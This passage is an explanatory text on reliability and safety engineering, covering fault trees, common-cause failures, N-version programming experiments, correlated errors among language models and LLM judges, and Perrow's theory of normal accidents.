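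The underlying problem is that the marks are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. If the top level were labelled 20 instead of 10, the levels would stay in the same order, but the brake line would score 120, twice as much as the glove box. The comparison therefore depends partly on how someone chose to number the levels.

Guidance for the older method already called for attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a rating called *action priority* (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up its three marks in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection, and reads off a rating of high, medium or low. For a high rating, the team must either find an improvement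 or write down why the existing controls are good enough. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another widely used standard, introduced the same method.

In a reader's comment on Barsalou's article, Richard Harpster calls the new handbook's methodology flawed and says that it has always been about selling software. Action priority does fix the arithmetic, since a likely and deadly failure can no longer tie with a nuisance, but it cannot correct the scores that go into the table. If a team scores a new part 2 for occurrence because nobody has seen it fail yet, that guess counts the same as a 2 based on twenty years of records.

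### Working down from one bad event

In FMEA, the analyst starts with parts and works out what each failure would lead to. A *fault tree* works in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event, such as the loss of cooling water, back to its possible causes. The analyst writes this event at the top, its immediate causes below it, and then the causes of those causes, stopping at events simple enough to have a known probability. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is sufficient, and an AND gate joins them when all of them must happen.

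In the tree for the cooling circuit, flow stops if the valve sticks closed OR if pump A AND pump B both fail. An analyst can read off the *minimal cut sets*, which PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview* defines as the smallest sets of events that cause the top event if they all occur. This circuit has two, the valve sticking closed and both pumps failing. Pump A failing and the valve sticking closed would also stop the flow, but this set is not minimal because the valve alone is enough. A minimal cut set with only one event is a single point of failure.

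The pair of pumps, which the FMEA table had no row for, therefore appears in the fault tree automatically. The tree also gives a probability. Suppose that on any one run each pump has a 0.01 chance of failing when needed and the valve has a 0.0002 chance of sticking closed. If the pumps fail independently, which they would not if they shared a faulty power supply, both fail with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

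Adding the valve gives 0.0001 + 0.0002 = 0.0003, or about three lost flows in 10,000 runs. (The sum counts the runs in which both things happen twice, but there are so few of these that the exact answer is 0.00029998.)

Knowing how much each failure contributes to the risk is often more useful than knowing the total. The valve is fifty times as reliable as a pump, but it accounts for two-thirds of the risk because nothing backs it up. Again assuming independent failures, adding a second valve beside the first would reduce the total to about 0.0001, while adding a third pump, the choice a designer would make from failure rates alone, would reduce it only to about 0.0002.

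### From failure to harm

*Probabilistic risk assessment* extends the calculation to the damage an accident would cause. The analyst lists the events that could start an accident and the safeguards that would then have to work, and uses fault trees to estimate how often each safeguard would fail. For each combination of working and failed safeguards, the analyst estimates the probability of the outcome and how much damage it would do.

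Suppose the engine has a cut-out that switches it off when it overheats, and the cut-out fails one time in 50. The engine is wrecked only if the water stops and the cut-out fails, which has a probability of 0.0003 × 0.02, or six in a million per run. If the engine is worth $5 million, the expected loss is $30 per run. A second valve would reduce that loss by $20 per run, so at 100 runs a year it is worth buying if it costs less than $2,000 a year to own.

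These figures are all estimates, and their errors do not always cancel out. Suppose the true failure probabilities of the pumps and the valve could each be three times higher or lower than the analyst believes. At the high end, the chance of losing the flow is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.0006 = 0.0015, five times the original estimate. At the low end, it is about 0.00008. The pumps' contribution changes by a factor of nine because both pumps are the same model and the analyst took both figures from the same data, so if the data understate one pump's failure probability, they understate the other's too. An analyst who treated the two errors as unrelated would report a range that was too narrow, and readers could not easily tell.

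Organisations have also rejected these calculations simply because the results were unwelcome. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from using quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime, it relied on FMEA and other methods that did not produce a probability. The early figure may well have been wrong, but dropping the calculation did not make the missions safer.

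NASA dates the nuclear industry's use of probabilistic risk assessment to the period after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. The industry's regulators were interested earlier. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) mentions a course on system safety and reliability analysis that had run since 1975 for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff and contractors.

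### How much a test can prove

If the estimates are doubtful, engineers can instead run the system and count its failures. This works well for a pump that fails once in 100 runs, but not for a system that must almost never fail.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*λ* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

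If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n* per hour, because at any higher rate a run that long without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance. A thousand hours without a failure therefore support an upper limit of about three failures per thousand hours, and a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many hours.

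*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the best-known requirement of this kind, that civil airliners should have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The official figure excludes software faults, and Littlewood and Strigini ask whether anyone could demonstrate such a rate for software. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing ten copies at once would reduce this to about 34,000 years.

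Littlewood and Strigini show that requiring no more than one failure per billion hours is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause a disaster. Their figure implies about 100 million total hours of operation. Even if the whole fleet flew until retirement without a single failure, the record would only show that the rate was below about three per 100 million hours, which is thirty times the required limit. That evidence would also come only after the aircraft had carried passengers for decades.

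In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) reach the same conclusion by calculating how long a tester would have to wait for one failure. If a system is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

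One way to try to shorten the wait is to run the software faster than it would run in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could meet their target in 16 days of testing. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip.

Another approach is to fix bugs as they are found and extrapolate from the rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and waiting for the last one to appear would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same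 pattern in a military-style command and control system. Running it nearly twelve times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The most tempting shortcut is to multiply small probabilities, as in the fault tree for the pumps, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose several teams write separate versions of a program, the system takes a majority vote, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them should fail together only about once in several billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider the case where the true rate is one joint failure in ten million hours. There is then a 92% chance that a century of testing would show no joint failures, and the testers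 would probably conclude that the versions were independent and claim that the system was hundreds of times safer than it is. To rule this out, they would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

Engineers have other evidence, such as design reviews and experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining it with test results raises the reliability anyone can justify claiming, but not by enough. Official guidance has not fully settled the matter. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at the most demanding safety level, but states elsewhere that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli saw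 only two honest options and found neither very appealing. Engineers could accept a much weaker requirement or stop claiming that experiments had confirmed the strict one.

### Causes that are missing from the list

Testing still has one advantage over calculation because it counts every failure that occurs, including those with causes nobody thought of. If the cooling circuit completed 10,000 realistic runs without losing its flow, this would support an upper limit of about 0.0003 on the probability of failure per run, the same figure as from the fault tree. The test result would be much stronger evidence, because the fault tree covers only two pumps and a valve.

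The missing causes are often interactions between parts. Suppose pump B draws a surge of current when it starts, which briefly lowers the voltage in the building and resets the valve's electronic controller. The controller is programmed to close the valve whenever it resets. When pump A stops, pump B starts correctly, but the valve closes and the water stops.

Every row of the FMEA table could look reasonable to the person who filled it in. The row for pump A lists pump B taking over, which it does. Nobody would add a row for pump B starting normally, because that isn't a failure. The fault tree is also wrong, because the failure of pump A is now a minimal cut set by itself. The real chance of losing the flow is about 0.0102 per run, 34 times the calculated figure, and more accurate data on the pumps and the valve would not have revealed the error. The surge is easy to add to the tree once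 someone knows about it. Switching off pump A once with the whole circuit connected would have exposed it, but testing pump B on a bench probably would not have.

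## Redundancy, layers of defence and failures with a common cause

Engineers install backup parts because each one added greatly reduces the chance that all of them fail together. If a cooling circuit has two pumps that each fail once in 100 runs, and they fail for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same run only once in 10,000. A third such pump lowers that to once in a million. Buying a second pump is also easier than making a single pump a hundred times more reliable, which few manufacturers could do.

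The argument for redundancy assumes that components fail for unrelated reasons, but they often have causes of failure in common. Two pumps in one building usually share a power supply, a maintenance crew and a floor that can flood. If they are the same model, they also share any design flaws. A single cause can then disable both, much as one misread drawing may have ruined all four gauges on the rocket sled.

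### What a shared cause costs

The *beta-factor model* is the simplest way to put shared causes into the calculation. It divides each part's failures into those that affect only that part and those whose cause disables all the parts together. The fraction in the shared group is *β*. If each pump fails with probability *p*, a shared cause strikes with probability *βp*, and each pump fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − *β*)*p*. The probability that both fail is then roughly

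*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

If *p* is 0.01 and a tenth of each pump's failures are shared, the pair fails with probability 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. This is about 11 times the 0.0001 expected if the pumps failed independently. The shared tenth causes more than 90% of the pair's failures.

| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
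| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

The first term, *βp*, does not shrink as pumps are added, so no number of spares can improve on a single pump by more than a factor of 1/*β*, here 10. A third pump is almost worthless. Cutting *β* from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce the pair's failure probability to about 0.0002, and a designer might get some of the way there by buying the second pump from another manufacturer, putting it in another room and having a different crew service it. (The same *β* would also reverse the earlier result for the cooling circuit, because the pumps would then contribute about five times as much risk as the valve.)

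*β* is hard to estimate. Shared failures are rare, so a single plant may have none on record, and the analyst then has to use a figure from elsewhere or guess. Raising *β* from 0.02 to 0.2 increases the pair's failure probability sevenfold. The model is also crude for larger groups because it assumes that a shared cause disables every part, whereas a bad batch of bearings might disable only two pumps out of four.

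The assumption that parts fail independently is most believable when they fail from wear, since two bearings rarely wear out in the same hour. A design mistake, however, is in every copy from the first day. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which describes a study led by NASA, draws this contrast and adds that the success of redundant hardware therefore does not automatically carry over to software, which has design faults but does not wear out.

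### Slices with holes in them

James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, created the best-known model of redundancy across a whole organisation. In his *Swiss cheese model*, each layer of defence, such as training, an alarm or an inspection, is a slice of cheese with holes in it. If a hazard gets through a hole in one slice, the next slice usually stops it. An accident happens when the holes line up and the hazard passes through every slice.

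The model distinguishes two kinds of hole. *Active failures are* slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects show up quickly. *Latent failures* are weaknesses left by designers, managers and others, and they can go unnoticed for years. A technician's forcing of the Proton rocket's sensors into place upside down was an active failure. The mounting plate that let him do it and the electrical tests that could not reveal the error were latent failures.

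If four layers of defence each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies the study of past disasters to AI, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object to this assumption of independence. They group the Swiss cheese model with older ideas that treat failure as random, and argue that risk depends on how a system is built and run. They also criticise organisations for multiplying the failure probabilities of individual components, getting a tiny number, and then ignoring the risk.

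The objection holds for the multiplication but applies less well to the model as a whole, because latent failures can cause holes to line up. A single budget cut can shorten training, delay the repair of an alarm and remove an inspector, opening holes in three slices.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a plant is short of staff one day in ten. On a normal day each of its four layers fails 5% of the time, and on a short-staffed day 55% of the time. Averaged over all days, each layer still fails one time in ten. But the probability that all four fail is

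0.9 × 0.05⁴ + 0.1 × 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.0092,

or 92 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the bad days. An auditor who measured each layer separately over a year would get four correct failure rates and a hopelessly wrong answer for the plant.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Running several copies of a program does not protect against a design fault, because they all fail on the same input. In 1977 and 1978, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote among their outputs. They hoped that different programmers would make different mistakes.

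By the mid-1980s, systems with two versions of a program were in use. One controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and another controlled railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden. Some advocates wanted to go much further, and one suggestion was to get software by mail order from hobbyists. These advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that developers could skip calculating correct test results because they could assume that two versions that agreed were right.

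All of this assumed that failures were independent, which nobody had properly tested. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) because they suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work alone.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program took in simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor by checking 15 conditions, such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. An earlier experiment had used the specification and exposed its ambiguities. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove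 shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared all 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times. From the 27 failure rates it is possible to calculate how often two or more versions should fail on the same input if they fail independently. The probability for one input is

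1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the probability that no version fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. Over a million inputs this comes to 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual count was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations too high. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than the overall figure suggests. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program, whose author lived about 3,000 miles away, failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in a million, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3.

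About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. One such fault arose where the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at a chosen point is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

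### The critics and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming casual, the problem too small and the 200 tests inadequate, and said that more disciplined work at UCLA had given different results.

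The reply refutes the claim about different results. The later UCLA study counted identical faults, and reported only one pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. But a voting system compares outputs, and two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. NASA's experiment, on which Kelly was a researcher, did test for it, using 20 versions and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected it.

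The complaint about the versions' quality is also weak. The average version in the 1986 experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier study by Kelly, although Kelly may have chosen especially difficult inputs. On diversity, Knight and Leveson argued that their specification was short because it left the choice of method to the programmer, while UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms and so left less room for the versions to differ.

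Joseph also argued that a system had not failed if most of its versions were wrong in different ways, because no wrong answer would win the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that, by this standard, a program could become perfectly reliable by crashing every time. Their reply is convincing for a flight control system, which has to keep working, but less so for the Swedish signals, which turned red whenever the two programs disagreed.

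Critics could fairly point out that the result came from students working on one small problem. Knight and Leveson said so themselves, and they never claimed that N-version programming was useless. Groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs per million, a large improvement on the 700 for an average single version. But if the versions had failed independently, as the theory assumed, the groups would have failed on only about one input per million.

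### Why separate work does not give separate failures

D. E. Eckhardt and L. D. Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. It holds even if the programmers work in complete isolation from one another, and assumes only that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Write *θ*(*x*) for the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*. This is the difficulty of the input. The average of *θ* over all inputs is *p*, the failure probability of a typical version. If two programmers work separately, the probability that both versions fail on a particular input *x* is *θ*(*x*)². To get the probability of joint failure on a random input, average that square over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

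P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(*θ*).

The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the versions fail together with probability greater than *p*², even though they were written independently.

Suppose that each version fails a tenth of the time on the hardest 1% of inputs and never on the rest. Then *p* is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and independence predicts a joint failure once in a million inputs. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times higher. A failure of the first version is a sign that the input is hard, which raises the second version's chance of failing from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The same reasoning applies to the short-staffed plant, with bad days in place of hard inputs.

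The 1986 experiment fits this account well. Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to have two groups of programmers use methods so different that they find different inputs hard. The covariance between the two groups' difficulties then replaces the variance in the formula, and it can be zero or negative. In the example above, if the second group's hard 1% did not overlap with the first group's, the two versions would never fail together. But putting the groups in separate offices does not make them find different inputs hard, and it is difficult to know in advance which differences in method would.

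### Different AI models, similar mistakes

N-version programming stayed rare partly because paying several teams to write the same program is expensive. Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it write and run programs. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models from several companies, asked each for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust, and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 tests.

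| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 27 students | AI coding agents |
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

One very bad program inflates the expected figure for the whole group, which makes the ratio look better than in 1986. If the 13 Pascal versions had failed independently, we would expect fewer than three joint failures, but there were 419. The most common fault was again geometrical. To find the smallest circle containing three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Programs in all three languages had this fault.

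Ron and colleagues are enthusiastic about majority voting among three versions, because it cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit. In 10,296 of the trios, at least two versions were flawless and could always outvote the third. Most of the fall in the average comes from outvoting the one terrible program. A version picked at random had a 44% chance of being one that sometimes failed, compared with 32% for a random trio.

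*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test, which used 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions of a program raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, this figure fell below 30%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

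Similar patterns appear when models answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

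Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, saw the same trend across 130 models with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike good models are. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that was possible beyond chance:

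(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Even after this correction, the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Part of this may have less worrying explanations. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so two models could choose the same one without having much else in common. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error. This would affect the best models most, since they make the fewest real errors. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main cause. Both studies rely on multiple-choice questions and mostly on models from 2024 or earlier, though the programming results from 2026 suggest that newer models still have the problem.

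### One model checking another

These results matter because developers often use one language model to mark the work of another, which is called *LLM-as-a-judge*. The judge is a layer of defence, and in the Swiss cheese model an error that both models share is a hole in the same place in both slices. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and a judge misses a tenth of those errors. Only 1% of the answers are wrong and undetected. If the judge would have made half of the same errors, and so accepts them, and misses a tenth of the rest, 5.5% of the answers are wrong and undetected. The judge catches 45% of the errors instead of 90%.

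Kim and colleagues found, as expected, that judges gave weaker models higher marks than they deserved, by accepting wrong answers that the judge would also have given, and marked down models better than themselves. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Choosing a judge from another company removes only part of this bias.

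Using a panel of judges does not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, their votes contain about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

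independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. As with the pumps, there is a ceiling. However many judges of this kind join the panel, it can never be worth more than 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one, and the panel's accuracy of 72.0% was practically the same as the best single judge's 71.8%.

Some of those errors are debatable, because the items came from a collection chosen to study human disagreement. But that disagreement explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or about 14% with a finer breakdown. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, *θ* has to measure what is difficult for language models, which is evidently not the same as what is difficult for people. Pairing a model with a human reviewer may therefore work better than pairing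 it with a second model of equal accuracy.

A panel of ten judges did a little better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which estimates that they were worth 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had more strongly correlated errors than two different models, but changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the correlation.

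Much as with pumps, adding a second model helps, but adding a check that works in a different way helps more, such as running a program and comparing its output with known results instead of asking a model whether the code looks right. Anyone who relies on a panel of models should test it on questions with known answers and measure how often its members get the same questions wrong, because this can't be worked out from their individual scores.

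### When a spare makes things worse

In the cases so far, a shared cause has at worst made a backup useless. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that redundancy can also make a system less safe. Knight and Leveson mention in a footnote that redundant parts can make a system less reliable simply because there are more parts to fail.

Whether this happens depends on what the extra part can do when it goes wrong. An additional pump might leak, flood the room and cause the loss of cooling it was meant to prevent. In the example with *β* = 0.1, the second pump reduces the chance of losing cooling from 0.01 to 0.0011, so it makes the system safer unless it causes such a loss in more than about nine runs out of 1,000. A third pump reduces the chance by only 0.00008, so it makes the system less safe if it causes a loss more often than once in 12,500 runs.

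False alarms raise a similar problem. If either of two detectors can shut a machine down, a real danger is less likely to go unnoticed, but needless shutdowns are about twice as common. This is acceptable where stopping is safe. The Gothenburg signals could turn red, and the A310's crew could land with the flap computers disconnected. For a system that must keep running, such as the controls of an aircraft that cannot fly without them, an extra detector that can shut it down may be more dangerous than the fault it is meant to detect.

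People also behave differently when they know there is a backup. If one careful inspector misses 10% of defects, two who work just as carefully, and independently, miss 1%. But each may relax because the other is there. If each then catches only 60% of defects, together they miss 16%, more than one careful inspector would miss alone. To do better than that inspector, they must each catch more than about 68%. The danger is greatest when the inspectors know about each other and nobody checks how well either of them does, as with a form that needs three signatures. Planting a few defects would show whether the second inspection helps.

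Managers can also lose the benefit of redundancy by treating a backup as permission to buy worse parts. Those who thought N-version programming would make less reliable versions acceptable were proposing this trade. If failures are independent, two pumps that each fail one time in ten are together as reliable as one pump that fails one time in 100. But if a tenth of each pump's failures are shared, the two fail together about 18 times in 1,000, nearly twice as often as the single better pump.

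## Perrow's concept of the normal accident

Safety equipment can cause accidents as well as prevent them. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown, according to Princeton University Press' *Normal Accidents*. The sociologist Charles Perrow, a specialist in organisations, made this problem central to a theory of accidents. He turned to the subject after a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. According to the abstract of his 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*, he found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or the social sciences, so he set out to create one.

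Perrow argued that in some systems, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody anticipated and spread before anyone understands what is happening. He called this a *normal accident* or *system accident*.

"Normal" describes the system, not how often the accident happens. In a passage from the 1999 edition, excerpted in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), Perrow compares such an accident with dying, which is normal for people although each person does it only once, and adds that system accidents are uncommon, even rare. His earlier article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981), was gloomier. It called them "infrequent, but far from rare" and predicted about sixteen more serious accidents or near-accidents at American nuclear plants in five years. The plants would run for a combined 400 years in that time, so the forecast was one per 25 years of operation.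 The definition would hold even if that forecast were badly wrong, which makes the theory hard to test.

### Incidents, accidents and system accidents

Perrow divides a system into subsystems, units and parts. In a power station, a valve is a part, a steam generator is a unit, and a cooling circuit that contains several such units is a subsystem. He uses "component" more broadly than engineers usually do, to cover design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment. A misleading manual can therefore be a failed component.

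Perrow uses "accident" more narrowly than usual. As the podcast Talking About Organizations paraphrases him, an accident damages a system so that it cannot be used again, whereas in an incident a shutdown or another remedy saves the system and normal operation can resume. By this definition, a false alarm at NORAD, the American air defence command, was only an incident. Its warning system showed Soviet missiles on the way, and bomber crews started their engines, but within three minutes officers established that there had been no launch. A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the alarm. NORAD continually sent its command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles, and the chip changed the zero to a two.

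Accidents are either *component failure accidents*, in which one or more components fail and the consequences follow in an anticipated sequence, or *system accidents*, in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, identifies a normal accident by the number of failures and whether the sequence came as a surprise, not by the size of the disaster.

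Perrow opens with the example of a bad morning at home, summarised in Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*. Someone with a job interview cracks the coffee pot, then leaves home with the car keys locked inside. The neighbour's car has a dead generator, and the buses are on strike. Each failure is trivial and has a backup. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the way the failures combined, not to any one of them.

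### Linear and complex interactions

A *linear interaction* is either expected, because it is part of the normal sequence of production, or unplanned but plainly visible. If a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, for example, nobody planned it, but the operator knows what will happen next. A *complex interaction* is invisible or hard to understand at the time. Either nobody intended it, or designers did but operators rarely encounter it and have forgotten it.

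An accident aboard the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, on the Mississippi near New Orleans, illustrates a complex interaction. The tanker grazed a submerged wreck that was wrongly marked on some charts, and oil began to seep from a gash in the hull. The gash happened to be where the tank met the pump room. Heat in the pump room thinned the oil, which leaked through a seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew, perhaps not realising that oil was burning, sprayed water on the fire and spread it. When trained firefighters later opened a door, three small, nearly empty gas cylinders stored just inside went off in a series of explosions. The firefighters thought oil vapour was exploding and retreated.

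No one had designed a connection between the cargo tank and the engine room. They were simply close together, which is one of the marks that Perrow uses to tell complex systems from linear ones. Perrow (2001), in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, gives eight:

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| equipment close together | equipment spread out |
| one part serves several others | each part serves one other |
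| interconnected subsystems | separate subsystems |
| few possible substitutes | easy substitution |
| many feedback loops | few feedback loops |
| controls with several purposes that affect one another | separate controls with one purpose each |
| indirect information about what is happening | direct information |
| limited understanding of the process | extensive understanding |

Saving money can make a system more complex. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage of a process to warm another, so a fault in either stage can upset both. But complexity is not the same as size or sophistication. Perrow describes the production of fighter aircraft as linear, though far from simple. Even in the most complex systems, most interactions are linear.

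### Tight and loose coupling

*Tight coupling* means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", in a passage of Perrow's that the essay *when accidents are normal* quotes. Trouble in one place then quickly reaches the next. Perrow lists six marks:

| Tightly coupled systems | Loosely coupled systems |
|---|---|
| processes cannot wait | delays are possible |
| steps must come in a fixed order | the order can change |
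| only one method reaches the goal | other methods are available |
| little slack in supplies, equipment and staff | some slack |
| buffers and backups exist only if someone designed them in | people can find them when needed |
| few substitutes, all planned in advance | people can improvise substitutes |

Loose coupling gives people time to work out what is wrong, so it can make up for complexity. But Perrow notes that designers often leave obvious safety devices out of loosely coupled systems because they expect someone to improvise.

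He put the two dimensions together in a chart:

| | Mostly linear interactions | Many complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | dams | nuclear plants |
| **Loose coupling** | assembly lines | universities |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can usually understand what is happening, but they may be unable to stop it in time because the water keeps flowing. A failure in the middle of an assembly line does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and Perrow counts manufacturing as loosely coupled. A university has many unexpected interactions, some of them welcome, but another teacher can replace an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants combine complex interactions with tight coupling, and Perrow expects system accidents in this corner of the chart.

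A system's place on the chart can change. Jet engines are more linear than the piston engines they replaced, and air traffic control became more loosely coupled when controllers could keep aircraft in separate lanes. A system can also move the other way within hours. Perrow argues that the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* moved his voyage towards the complex and tightly coupled corner by hurrying. He took a short cut through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours, because he would have to wait five days if he missed the tide in Wales. Fishing boats delayed his last turn, and he was going at full speed. When he ordered the helmsman to turn hard left, nothing happened, because he had forgotten to take the steering off automatic. The ship struck rocks and spilled 100,000 tons of oil.

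A job's place on the chart is also easy to misjudge in advance. Staff planning work on a well at Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform, did not consider the job particularly complex or dangerous. When they lost control of the well, they had to guess what was happening underground from vague symptoms. They needed more drilling mud to stop the gas, but a supply ship might have ignited the gas rising through the sea, and the main power supply needed to pump the mud was off to avoid the same risk. SINTEF concludes that complexity and coupling change more than Perrow implied, although he had already made a similar point in his account of the *Torrey Canyon*.

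### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

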